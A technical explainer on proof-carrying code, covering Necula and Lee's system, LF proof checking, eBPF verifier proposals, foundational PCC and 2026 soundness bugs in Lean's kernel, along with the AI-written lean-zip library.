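Some changes to the code go undetected. Renaming r2 throughout the program leaves the safety predicate unchanged, because r2 does not appear in it. Changing instruction 4 to add 2 instead of 1 also leaves the predicate unchanged. In both cases the original proof is still valid and the program is still safe, but the second change makes the program do something its author did not intend. Necula and Lee describe PCC programs as completely tamper-proof because any tampering is "either detected or harmless". This is true only if "harmless" means that the program still obeys the policy.

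### Loops

The backwards method needs the formula for the next instruction, but in a loop the generator may not have reached that instruction yet. The generator would also go round the loop indefinitely if it tried to follow every possible run. As with Hoare's division program, the solution is an invariant.

In PCC, the producer has to find the invariants. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, a paper from 1997, has the producer add at least one invariant to every loop as an annotation. When the generator reaches an annotation with invariant I, it uses I as the formula for that point and stops. It then treats the code after the annotation as a separate program with I as its precondition. For a function with one loop, this leaves two formulas to prove:

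```
the precondition implies that the code before the loop is safe
    and that I is true when the loop begins

I implies that one pass through the loop is safe,
    that I is true again at the end of the pass,
    and that the postcondition is true if the function returns
```

The annotations come from the same untrusted source as the code, but the consumer can use them safely because the proof has to justify them. If a producer annotates a loop with the invariant "false", everything inside the loop is easy to prove, since a false assumption implies anything. But the first formula then requires a proof that "false" is true when the loop begins. The invariant "true" holds trivially at the start and after every pass, but it doesn't help prove that the loop's memory accesses are allowed.

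Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand for one of their programs, a 39-instruction checksum routine. For a policy about types, a compiler can produce the invariants automatically because it already tracks the type of value each register holds.

### A policy about types

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, a later textbook chapter with the same title as the 1997 paper, gives an example with a loop. The code adds up a list whose elements are whole numbers or pairs of whole numbers. A list is either 0, if it is empty, or the address of two 4-byte words that contain the first element and the rest of the list. To tell the elements apart, the program stores a number k as 2k + 1, which is odd, and a pair as its address, which is even. In the code below, x holds the list and acc the total so far:

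```
 2  Loop:  (invariant)
 3         if x ≠ 0 jump to Cons
 4         result := acc
 5         return
 6  Cons:  t := Mem[x]           first element
 7         if t is even jump to Pair
 8         t := t div 2          recover k from 2k + 1
 9         acc := acc + t
10         jump to Tail
11  Pair:  s := Mem[t]           first number of the pair
12         acc := acc + s
13         t := Mem[t + 4]       second number
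14         acc := acc + t
15  Tail:  x := Mem[x + 4]       rest of the list
16         jump to Loop
```

The precondition is that x is a list of this kind and that memory is well typed, meaning that every address assigned a type contains a value of that type. The loop invariant is the same as the precondition. The postcondition is that memory is still well typed.

This generator works forwards. It gives the registers and memory symbolic starting values, such as x₁ and m₁, and follows each path through the code while recording what the proof may assume and what it must establish. For a pass in which the first element is a pair, the record is:

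```
line  2   assume  x₁ is a list and m₁ is well typed
line  3   assume  x₁ ≠ 0
line  6   prove   x₁ is a valid address
line  7   assume  sel(m₁, x₁) is even
line 11   prove   sel(m₁, x₁) is a valid address
line 13   prove   sel(m₁, x₁) + 4 is a valid address
line 15   prove   x₁ + 4 is a valid address
line 16   prove   sel(m₁, x₁ + 4) is a list
                  and m₁ is well typed
```

The condition for line 11 takes the most work to prove, because the program uses a value it has just read from memory as an address. By one of the policy's rules, x₁ points to an element followed by another list, since x₁ is a list and is not 0. Memory is well typed, so the word at x₁ is an element, and an element that is even must be the address of a pair. By another rule, any value with a pointer type is a valid address. This is the only rule in the policy for proving an address valid, so programs can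 access only memory to which the policy has given a type.

If the program skipped the test on line 7 and treated every element as a pair, the producer could not prove that the element is even. The program would sometimes use an ordinary number as an address.

The example needs only a few rules about types, but a policy for a whole language needs many more. A version of the system for Java's types had about 150 rules. Each rule has to be true, since one false rule could let an unsafe program through, so whoever changes the rules must prove them sound again.

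### Safe but wrong programs

The policy for the list program does not restrict the result, so a function that returned 0 for every list would satisfy it with a very short proof. The program that adds 2 instead of 1 to the data word is safe for the same reason.

According to Necula, the technique behind the generator can verify that a program is fully correct as well as safe. For example, the consumer could add the postcondition that the result is the sum of the list, and the producer would have to prove that too. But the consumer would first have to define the sum of a list in logic, and would need another specification for the next program. A safety policy needs to be written only once for thousands of programs, and the consumer doesn't need to know what any of them are for.

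Safety policies can cover more than memory. Necula describes a consumer that lets programs read local files and send data over the network, but not send anything after reading a file. To enforce this, the generator keeps a symbolic record of the program's calls. At each call to `send`, it adds the condition that the record contains no earlier call to `read`. The policy is stricter than the consumer needs, because it also forbids reading a harmless file and then sending unrelated data. A precise policy would have to define which data counts as private and track it through the program.

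In principle, PCC can enforce any safety policy that an interpreter could enforce by checking the program as it runs. It can also enforce some policies that are hard to check at run time, such as a limit on the number of instructions a routine executes before it finishes.

### The same problem in Linux

Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel. These are written in eBPF, a language that grew out of the packet filters of the 1990s. A part of the kernel called the verifier analyses each program first and rejects any that it cannot show to be safe. The programs arrive without proofs, so the verifier has to find a safety argument for each one itself, and it sometimes rejects a safe program because it cannot find one.

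*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. The program writes u bytes to the start of the buffer, then writes up to 800 − u more bytes from position u. The second write can never go past byte 800, because u + (800 − u) = 800. But the verifier records only a range for each value, which is 0 to 800 for both the starting position and the length. It adds the two upper limits, concludes that the write might end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

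In Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a proposed set of changes to Linux, the kernel can ask for a proof in such cases. It constructs a formula stating that the program reaches this point and that the safety check fails. In simplified form, the formula for the buffer example is

```
0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800
```

An untrusted solver outside the kernel proves that the formula cannot be true, and the kernel checks the proof. The proof for this program has 33 steps, 20 of which deal only with converting between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Sun reports that the method let the kernel accept 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had previously rejected. The method depends on the new proof checker, in which Cai and colleagues later found 13 bugs.

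In Sun's design, the kernel pauses and requests a proof when it needs one. Cai and colleagues also describe Proof-Carrying BPF, a version closer to the 1996 protocol, in which the compiler works out in advance which proofs the kernel will need and attaches them to the program. Both versions keep the existing verifier and use proofs only where its analysis fails.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for a conference talk, goes further and moves the search for a safety argument out of the kernel entirely. The program arrives with its loop invariants, and the kernel checks that each one is true when the loop begins, stays true after every pass, and is strong enough to show that the memory accesses are safe. The existing verifier may instead have to explore the same loop repeatedly. The prototype so far handles only some eBPF programs, and the proposal describes its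 results as preliminary.

### Proofs and signatures

Many systems decide whether to run a program by checking a digital signature, which confirms that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this code. Necula and Lee point out that someone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. In the 1997 paper, Necula calls the approach weak because it depends on personal authority, and even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

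Linux checks a program's signature and its safety separately. Alden (2025) reports in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* that support for signed eBPF programs entered the kernel in version 6.18. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* page, a valid signature establishes "origin and integrity", not safety. A signed program must still pass the verifier, like any other program.

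Signatures do have practical advantages over proofs. Necula and Lee expected them to be quicker to check and much quicker to produce, although somebody has to manage the keys. Signatures also detect changes that proof checking would miss. If an attacker altered the seven-instruction program to add 2 instead of 1, its proof would still pass, but the author's signature would no longer match the code. A consumer who wants the author's program, and not just a safe one, therefore needs both a signature and a proof.

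## How the attached proof is checked, and what it costs

After computing the safety predicate, the consumer must check that the attached text proves it. Necula and Lee wrote their formulas and proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small typed language that Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin designed for describing logics. Checking a proof in LF is the same task as type-checking a program.

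### Proofs as typed terms

The author of a safety policy declares the formulas and rules of its logic as typed constants. Appel and colleagues give these declarations for implication:

```
form  : type
pf    : form → type
imp   : form → form → form
imp_e : pf (A imp B) → pf A → pf B
imp_i : (pf A → pf B) → pf (A imp B)
```

The first two lines introduce a type of formulas and, for each formula A, a type `pf A` whose values are the proofs of A. The constant `imp` builds the formula "A implies B" from A and B. The last two lines are the proof rules. `imp_e` takes a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A, and produces a proof of B. `imp_i` takes a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and produces a proof of "A implies B".

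In Martin-Löf's type theory an implication is itself a function type. In LF a formula is just a piece of data, and only its proofs have a type that mentions it. One checker can therefore handle any logic, since each policy declares the rules it needs. The arithmetic rule that the seven-instruction program relied on would look like this:

```
add_sub : pf (e₁ mod 2⁶⁴ = e₁) → pf (e₁ ⊕ e₂ ⊖ e₂ = e₁)
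```

Nobody can use `add_sub` without supplying a proof that e₁ is a valid register value.

Here is a short complete proof. It shows that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C:

```
imp_trans : pf (A imp B) → pf (B imp C) → pf (A imp C)
imp_trans(p₁, p₂) = imp_i(p₃ ↦ imp_e(p₂, imp_e(p₁, p₃)))
```

The arrow ↦ marks a function that takes p₃ as its input. The checker works out the type of each part from the inside:

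```
p₁                               pf (A imp B)
p₂                               pf (B imp C)
p₃                               pf A
imp_e(p₁, p₃)                    pf B
imp_e(p₂, imp_e(p₁, p₃))         pf C
p₃ ↦ imp_e(p₂, imp_e(p₁, p₃))    pf A → pf C
imp_i(...)                       pf (A imp C)
```

The last type matches the declared one, so the proof is valid. If p₁ and p₂ were swapped, the checker would reject `imp_e(p₂, p₃)` because it needs a proof of B, and p₃ is a proof of A.

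Each step of the proof includes the rule it uses and everything that rule needs, so the checker never has to search. It looks up the rule's type and compares it with the types of the parts. Sometimes it must simplify two types before comparing them, but this simplification always finishes.

Only the consumer may declare constants, because a producer who could declare them might add `invalid : pf A` and so have a proof of every formula.

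Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds to check the seven-instruction program. That program's file was 340 bytes, with 45 bytes for the code, 175 for a table of the proof rules it used, and 120 for the proof.

### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee's main experiment used four packet filters, which they wrote by hand in assembly language and ran on a 175-megahertz DEC Alpha:

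| Filter | Accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets to a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The checker used at most 25 kilobytes of memory. Producing a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. At first, the programmer also had to give the prover some facts about arithmetic.

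Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. They compared PCC with three alternatives: interpreting the filter, as the BSD Packet Filter does; inserting checks into its machine code, which is called software fault isolation (SFI); and compiling it from Modula-3.

The proof-carrying filters were fastest in every case, and the interpreted ones took about ten times as long. For Filter 4, the proof-carrying version took 0.17 microseconds per packet, against 0.23 with SFI and 0.33 in Modula-3. The comparison favored SFI because its filters could read anything in a 2,048-byte block around the packet, while the other filters had to stay within the packet.

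Filter 4 has to make up for the 1.71 milliseconds spent on checking its proof. Dividing that time by the time saved on each packet gives the number of packets it must process first:

| Compared with | Saved per packet (µs) | Packets to break even | Time at 1,000 packets a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| interpreter | 1.4 | 1,200 | 1.2 s |
| Modula-3 | 0.16 | 10,500 | 10.5 s |
| SFI | 0.06 | 28,000 | 28 s |

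The Carnegie Mellon network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof within at most half a minute. A program that runs only a few times would not save enough time to justify the check.

The checksum routine, which has a loop, was 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version.

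### Why proofs grow

The proof of `imp_trans` above leaves out something that a fully explicit LF proof must include. Each rule also takes the formulas it applies to as arguments:

```
imp_i(A, C, p₃ ↦ imp_e(B, C, p₂, imp_e(A, B, p₁, p₃)))
```

Each formula now appears more than once. In a safety proof, A might be a page long and contain other formulas that the proof also repeats. According to Appel and colleagues, the explicit form can be exponentially larger than the short one.

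The safety predicate can grow exponentially too. The formula for a branch covers both paths, so if the paths meet again, it contains two copies of the formula for the code that follows. Twenty such branches in a row would produce about a million copies of the formula for the code after the last branch. Necula and Lee had not run into this problem, perhaps because people rarely write such programs by hand. They suggested putting an invariant where the paths meet, as for a loop, so that the proof covers the rest of the program only once.

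Necula shortened the proofs themselves by developing a version of LF that leaves out whatever the checker can reconstruct with a simple algorithm. In `imp_e(A, B, p₁, p₃)`, for example, the type of p₁ is `pf (A imp B)`, which already determines A and B, so the producer can send placeholders for them. This version doesn't allow every possible omission, because no algorithm can reconstruct them all. Appel and colleagues wanted the simplest possible checker, so they kept the repeated formulas but stored each one only once, with references to it wherever it occurs.

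### Replacing the proof with a string of bits

When Necula's group moved on to large Java programs, the proofs were still long but not very deep. Necula and Rahul therefore replaced the proof checker with a simple theorem prover that can try the policy's rules, and the proof with a string of bits, which they called an oracle, that specifies which rule the prover should use.

Suppose the prover has to show that x₁ is a pointer, in the program that adds up a list. It may assume that x₁ is a list and that x₁ ≠ 0, and two rules could apply:

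```
rule 0:  v is a pointer  if  v is an element and v is even
rule 1:  v is a pointer  if  v is a list and v ≠ 0
```

Without help, the prover would try rule 0, fail to show that x₁ is an element, then go back and try rule 1. If the next bit of the oracle is 1, the prover goes straight to rule 1. Both conditions of that rule are among the prover's assumptions, so the proof is finished with no further choices. The producer sends one bit instead of a term that names the rule, its formulas and the two assumptions.

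The time saved is larger when choices follow one another. Thirty choices between two rules give about a billion possible paths, and 30 bits pick out one of them. A wrong bit leads to a dead end, and the consumer rejects the program. It cannot lead to a false conclusion, because the prover still applies only the policy's rules.

For machine code compiled from Java, Necula and Rahul's oracles averaged 12% of the size of the code. This was a thirtieth of the size of earlier proofs, which must therefore have been about 3.6 times as large as the code. Oracles require a more complicated checker, which has to match goals against rules instead of only comparing types.

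### Compilers that write the proof

Nobody could write such proofs by hand for large programs. In 1996, Necula and Lee suggested that a compiler for a safe language, called a certifying compiler, could produce them, since it has already checked the types in the source program and only has to carry that reasoning over to the machine code. If a bug makes the compiler generate unsafe code, the code will not have a valid proof, so the consumer is still protected.

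Their first full certifying compiler, Touchstone, translated a type-safe subset of C into optimised Alpha code in the late 1990s. Special J did the same for Java. *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001), a talk abstract, reports that the Java system scaled to programs of up to 100,000 lines, with oracles 15% of the size of the machine code.

These compilers work automatically because they prove only what the source language already guarantees. For a policy such as the one about the kernel's process table, Java's types contain no useful evidence, so somebody would have to find the proof another way.

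### Stack maps and typed assembly

Typed assembly language, which Greg Morrisett, David Walker, Karl Crary and Neal Glew introduced in the late 1990s, uses types instead of a separate proof. The compiler gives each label in the code a type that specifies what every register must contain when the program jumps there. These types serve the same purpose as Necula's loop invariants. For the list program, the type of `Loop` would require x to hold a list and acc a whole number. The checker reads each block of code once and confirms that every jump satisfies the type of its target.

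Java has used a similar idea since version 6 (2006). A Java program reaches the user as bytecode, instructions for an abstract machine, and the user's computer checks the types in the bytecode before running it. The older method worked out the types at each point where execution paths meet, sometimes going over a loop several times until nothing changed. Java compilers now attach a stack map, a table of the types at those points, which the computer checks in a single pass. A false stack map does no harm because it fails this check. The method was first used on small devices such as early mobile phones, which had too little memory for the older analysis.

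Stack maps are probably the most widely used descendant of PCC, but they establish much less than a general safety proof could. As Necula and Lee noted, bytecode types cannot express that an index lies within an array, so Java has to check array bounds at run time.

### Proofs for the Linux kernel

Linux checks eBPF programs with its own verifier, which is itself a security risk. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021), in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers*, describe a bug from 2018. A program puts 2 in a register, shifts it left by 31 places, keeps the lowest 32 bits and shifts those right by 31 places. The register now holds 0, because 2 × 2³¹ is 2³², whose lowest 32 bits are all 0, but the verifier calculates 2. When the program subtracts 2, the verifier calculates 0 but the register holds −2, so the program can write to memory before the start of an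 array.

Nelson and colleagues built ExoBPF, a prototype in which the kernel would check Lean proofs instead of analysing programs. They wrote a new verifier in Lean and proved once that it never accepts an unsafe program. The proof for a particular program then only has to show that the verifier accepts that program. The general proof was 28 megabytes and took 7.5 seconds to check, which the kernel could do once and store the result. In their example, the proof for one program was 8 kilobytes and took 1.3 seconds to check. They listed three barriers to adoption: speed on real programs, adding a proof checker to the kernel, and maintaining proof generators in Lean. Cai and colleagues write that the project disbanded after its proofs turned out to be very large.

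Sun's later design, in which the kernel requests a proof only when its own analysis fails, keeps most proofs small. One example shifts an unknown 32-bit number right by 31 places, preserving its sign, and takes the bitwise AND of the result and −134. The shift leaves 0 or −1, so the final value is 0 or −134. The program also has a branch that runs only if the value is −136. This branch is unreachable, but the verifier doesn't detect that and rejects the program for an error inside it. The proof that the branch is unreachable has 715 steps and takes up 17 kilobytes, although a person could prove it in two sentences. Across Sun's tests, proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under 3 seconds to check.

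Most proofs take much less time to check. Cai and colleagues measured 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of the proofs the kernel received, both with Sun's checker and with Keel, their replacement for it. For the remaining 1.4%, the median was 110 microseconds with Sun's checker and 55 with Keel. Each of these proofs proves only one fact about a program, so the times are not directly comparable with ExoBPF's. With either checker, the kernel accepted 1,226 of 1,588 program files from real projects.

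A hostile producer could also send a huge proof to keep the kernel busy. Keel therefore limits time and memory in proportion to the size of the input, and rejects any proof that exceeds these limits. None of the proofs in the tests exceeded them.

In *VEP*, a 2025 system by Wu, Feng and colleagues, the programmer annotates the C source with conditions and loop invariants. A tool outside the kernel proves them, and a special compiler translates the proofs along with the code. Of 31 safe programs, the Linux verifier accepted 18, PREVAIL (another existing verifier) accepted 19, and VEP accepted all 31. All three rejected the 10 unsafe programs.

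VEP's perfect score required 254 lines of annotations for 1,254 lines of code. Ten of the safe programs were string functions from the C library, which use many loops and are not typical of eBPF, and the comparison used a version of Linux from 2021. Checking the proofs took an average of 2.5 to 8.4 milliseconds, depending on the group of programs, while the Linux verifier's analysis took less than 2.

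### Why most code still comes without a proof

The main obstacle, which Necula and Lee named in 1996, is producing the proofs, especially the loop invariants. Signing and sandboxing methods such as SFI need no proofs or invariants, and they work on any program, including one whose author has never heard of the consumer's policy.

The producer often gets only a modest benefit in return. Filter 4 saved 0.06 microseconds per packet compared with SFI. At 1,000 packets a second, that is 0.006% of the processor's time. The saving over the interpreter was much larger, but Linux now avoids the overhead of interpretation by compiling eBPF programs to machine code before running them. PCC can also enforce policies about more than memory, but this matters only to consumers who want such a policy and can specify it precisely.

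Writing and maintaining the policy also takes work. In Fink's proposal for eBPF, the policy has to describe every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource the kernel manages, and it has to change whenever they do. Fink lists this as a central open problem. The current verifier contains the same information, but in ordinary C code that kernel developers already know how to change.

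A consumer can also improve its own analysis instead of asking for proofs. When Sun proposed the new checker to the Linux developers, Starovoitov (2025), who maintains eBPF, replied that many of the rejected programs failed in similar ways, and asked what gaps the verifier had beyond the three examples in Sun's paper. Sun answered that removing duplicates reduced the roughly 1,500 files to 512 distinct cases. If a few patterns account for most of these, the developers could extend the verifier to recognise them instead of adding about 5,000 lines of proof checker to the kernel. A year later, Cai and colleagues still had to add Sun's patches to Linux themselves to test Keel.

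## What the consumer still has to trust

A proof saves the consumer from trusting the producer, but the consumer still has to trust whatever checks the proof and runs the code. Everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold makes up the trusted computing base. It can have seven layers:

| Layer | What the consumer assumes |
|---|---|
| Logic | The axioms and rules cannot prove a false statement. |
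| Checker | It accepts only proofs that follow the rules. |
| Statement of the theorem | It expresses the property the consumer wants. |
| Machine model | It describes each instruction as the processor executes it. |
| Compiler | The compiled program does what the source program does. |
| Runtime | The code that manages memory and does basic arithmetic works. |
| Hardware | The processor and memory behave as their manuals describe. |

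In PCC, the proof is about the machine code itself, so the consumer doesn't have to trust the producer's compiler. People who verify only a program's source code do have to trust a compiler, and mature compilers still have bugs, as the Csmith study found for C. Cloudflare's *How we found a bug in Go's arm64 compiler* (2025) describes a service on the company's ARM machines that crashed at random, eventually up to 30 times a day, because the Go compiler had generated code that failed only when the timing was unlucky. A proof about the service's source code would not have prevented these crashes.

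### Foundational proof-carrying code

In the PCC systems of the 1990s, much of the trusted code was in the verification-condition generator. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) gives the size of one commercial generator as 23,000 lines of C. If the generator had a bug, the producer might prove the wrong formula and the consumer would check the same one. Designers had proved the typing rules of such systems sound only on paper, and often in simplified form.

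Appel removed the generator. In foundational PCC, the consumer describes the processor in logic, and the producer proves a theorem directly about that description. A machine state consists of two functions, r for the contents of the registers and m for the contents of memory. Each instruction is a relation between the state before it and the state after it. For the instruction that loads register i from the address in register j plus a constant c, the relation is

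```
load(i, j, c):   r′(i) = m(r(j) + c)
                 and readable(r(j) + c)
                 and r′(x) = r(x) for every x ≠ i
                 and m′ = m
```

The first line describes the load and the last two say that nothing else changes. The second line is the safety policy. In Appel's example, readable(x) means 0 ≤ x < 1000. If a program tries to load from address 1,000, no state satisfies the relation, so the machine has no next state. Necula and Lee's abstract machine gets stuck in the same way, but they used it in a paper proof about their generator. Appel uses it to define safety:

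```
safe-state(r, m):  every state reachable from (r, m) has a next state

safe(p):  for every r, m and start,
          if program p is in memory m at address start
          and the machine is about to run the instruction at start,
          then safe-state(r, m)
```

Machine instructions are numbers, so a program is a list of numbers. To check a program of four instructions, the consumer asks the LF type checker whether the producer's proof P has the right type:

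```
t : pf (safe (8420; 2837; 2938; 2384; nil)) = P
```

The generator's rules, and the rules about types that Necula's policies included as axioms, become lemmas that the producer has to prove. Appel does this by defining a type as a set of values, where a value is a memory m together with an address or number x. In simplified form, the type of pairs is

```
(m, x) is in A × B   if   (m, m(x)) is in A
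                     and  (m, m(x + 1)) is in B
```

If memory holds 5 at address 108 and 7 at address 109, then 108 has the type "pair of whole numbers". The rule that the first word of an "A × B" has type A follows from the definition of "A × B", so nobody has to trust it. The producer can also introduce a new type system without any change by the consumer, because the proof contains all the definitions and lemmas it needs.

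Appel and colleagues later measured how much this saves. Java virtual machines of the time had between 50,000 and 200,000 lines of trusted code. Special J, which used conventional PCC, had 36,000, and the foundational checker had fewer than 2,700. Of these, 1,865 lines state the theorem, including the axioms it may rest on:

| Part of the statement | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
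| How numbers encode instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Safety | 105 |

Appel and colleagues kept the program that checks proofs and loads code to fewer than 835 lines, small enough for someone to inspect its machine code. They used no libraries, to avoid having to trust them.

The consumer has to trust every definition the statement uses. If `readable` wrongly included address 1,000, a program could read that address and still have a valid proof. Leaving an instruction out of the description is harmless, because the policy then treats the instruction as illegal and rejects programs that use it. The consumer doesn't have to trust definitions that appear only inside the proof, because the checker verifies them.

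Appel and colleagues cite an estimate that the first web browsers with Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 36,000 lines would contain 12 such bugs and 2,700 lines about one. The comparison is rough because a processor description is a different kind of text from a browser, and people can test it against the real chip.

A smaller trusted base means more work for the producer. The first version of Appel's types could describe function pointers and newly allocated memory, but not records whose fields change, which most programs use.

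### Soundness bugs in Lean's kernel

Lean and Rocq have richer logics than LF. For example, their kernels work out an induction rule for each data type a user defines, which makes the kernels more complicated. *Lean4Lean* (2024) says that people periodically reported soundness bugs in Rocq because many features of its kernel interact, and that Rocq's developers keep a public list of these bugs. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel partly for this reason, and nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

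In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the current kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1. This bug let a malicious metaprogram, which is code in a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file, get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. For proofs that may be written to deceive, the notes recommend the tool comparator, which this bug did not affect because it exports the proof and checks it in a separate process. Necula and Lee's consumers never had this problem, because they received proofs as data and ran none of the producer's code until the check was complete.

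The second bug could get a false proof past comparator too. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the case in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. For some complicated data types, the kernel constructs a simpler auxiliary type. In certain cases, this step dropped part of the original definition before the kernel had checked it, so a false proof could hide an error there. De Moura calls this an implementation bug because Lean's theory does not allow such definitions.

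Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a false statement and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released it as version 4.32.2.

Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, and users often check this list to make sure the proof assumes nothing unusual. This check did not expose the forged proof in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), which reports that the proof used no axioms and passed with full kernel checking enabled.

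Lean's developers then went over the kernel more thoroughly. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, from August 10, list twelve kernel changes. Five fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and two of the five could get a false proof past comparator. Another change dealt with a possible soundness bug, and the rest mostly added checks as a precaution. On August 21, version 4.33.1 fixed three more ways to prove a false statement, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models. According to the notes for version 4.34.0, these three need deliberately constructed input, so they don't endanger people who only check their own work. A consumer of PCC doesn't have that protection, because the proof comes from someone who may be hostile. The consumer may also have run the program before learning that its safety proof is false, and can't undo that the way mathematicians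 can withdraw a false theorem.

### A contradiction from compiled code

A different fault let the security company Trail of Bits "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the bug was outside the kernel. Lean can evaluate an expression by ordinary evaluation, which follows the logical definitions, or by native evaluation, which compiles the expression to machine code and runs it. Native evaluation is much faster, and Lean adds its result as an axiom.

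In Lean, the logical definition and the compiled code gave different results for a function that extracts part of a string. Given an extremely large starting position, the logical definition returned the empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. Combining the results proves that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. Dima had described how Lean replaces some definitions with faster code, sometimes without a proof that the two agree.

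Listing the axioms reveals the problem here, because the list for the false proof contains Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth from native evaluation. A consumer can refuse any proof that uses a native-evaluation axiom. The compiler and the replaced definitions then don't affect whether the theorem is true, though they still affect what the program does when it runs.

### How far independent checkers help

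Lean can export a proof in a format that independently written kernels can also check. Hindustan Times, writing about the Riemann hypothesis, says that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. We can test this on four of the 2026 faults, using the postmortem and Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1. Nanoda is a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean is written in Lean itself:

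| Fault in the official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a data type escaped checking | No such fault, but an older version had another bug at the same place | Same fault |
| Whether two terms counted as equal depended on earlier comparisons | Rejects both known false proofs | Not reported |
| A faulty test for whether something is a proposition | Accepted the same false proof | Probably not affected |
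| A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Not affected | Uses the same runtime |

A current copy of nanoda would therefore have caught three of the four faults. That is a substantial benefit, but less than we would expect if faults in different checkers were unrelated. Lean4lean shares the first fault because its programmers translated that part from the official kernel. The fourth was in code that both the official kernel and lean4lean use to count references to each object in memory. Programmers can also repeat each other's mistakes without copying any code, since every checker has to implement the same complicated rules.

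Kumar's false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before the official kernel's bug became known. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggests that both bugs were found at the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

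The disproof shows the difference between accidents and attacks. Every checker would accept a flawed proof written in good faith only if the proof happened to trigger a fault in each of them, so agreement between three checkers is strong evidence for the Riemann proof. A hostile producer can read the source code of all the public checkers and look for a single proof that they will all wrongly accept. Each additional checker makes this harder, but the consumer also has to keep all of them up to date.

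The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that compares proof checkers, helps people find faults in them before attackers do. In late November 2026 it ran 36 entries, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, on 150 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones. Twenty-seven entries accepted none of the invalid proofs, although some of these declined to check a few. The fastest entry checked Mathlib in about a minute of computing time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel, so running a second checker can add little computing time.

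There are fewer separate checkers than entries. Six entries accepted the same invalid proof, but they include two versions of metalean and two of nanoclo. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page describes another checker, a modified copy of nanoda. The tests cover only faults that somebody has already thought of. The official kernel now rejects all 97 invalid proofs, but nobody could have tested it for the July bugs before discovering them.

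Another approach is to verify the checker. Lean4lean's developers are working on a proof that their checker follows Lean's theory. A complete proof would expose any missing check, so the fault that lean4lean copied must lie in a part that the proof did not yet cover. Even with a complete proof, users would still have to trust that the theory is consistent. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's theory is consistent if a strengthened form of ordinary set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. Users would also have to trust whatever checked the proof, and the compiler and runtime that lean4lean uses.

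Checkers also depend on other people's code in less obvious ways. Lean's official kernel uses GMP, a library for large-number arithmetic. Older versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean's results wrong in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases included one of those versions until August 2026. Kernels that don't use GMP would catch the resulting errors.

### The lean-zip case

Lean-zip, a compression library written and verified by AI, shows how these layers matter in a real program. De Moura describes its origin in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Anthropic's model Claude convert zlib, a widely used C library, to Lean. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and needed little human guidance.

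The model first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core. That version passed zlib's existing tests. The model then stated and proved theorems about the code, and began a faster version that it would prove equivalent to the first. The main theorem says that decompressing a compressed file returns the original:

```
for every data and every compression level,
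if data is smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, then
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok data
```

The limit of 2³⁰ bytes, or one gigabyte, comes from how the proof shows that decompression ends. The model gave the program "fuel", a counter that decreases as the program runs, and chose a limit large enough to finish the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. In the version Lean's developers presented in June 2026, the caller chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data up to that size.

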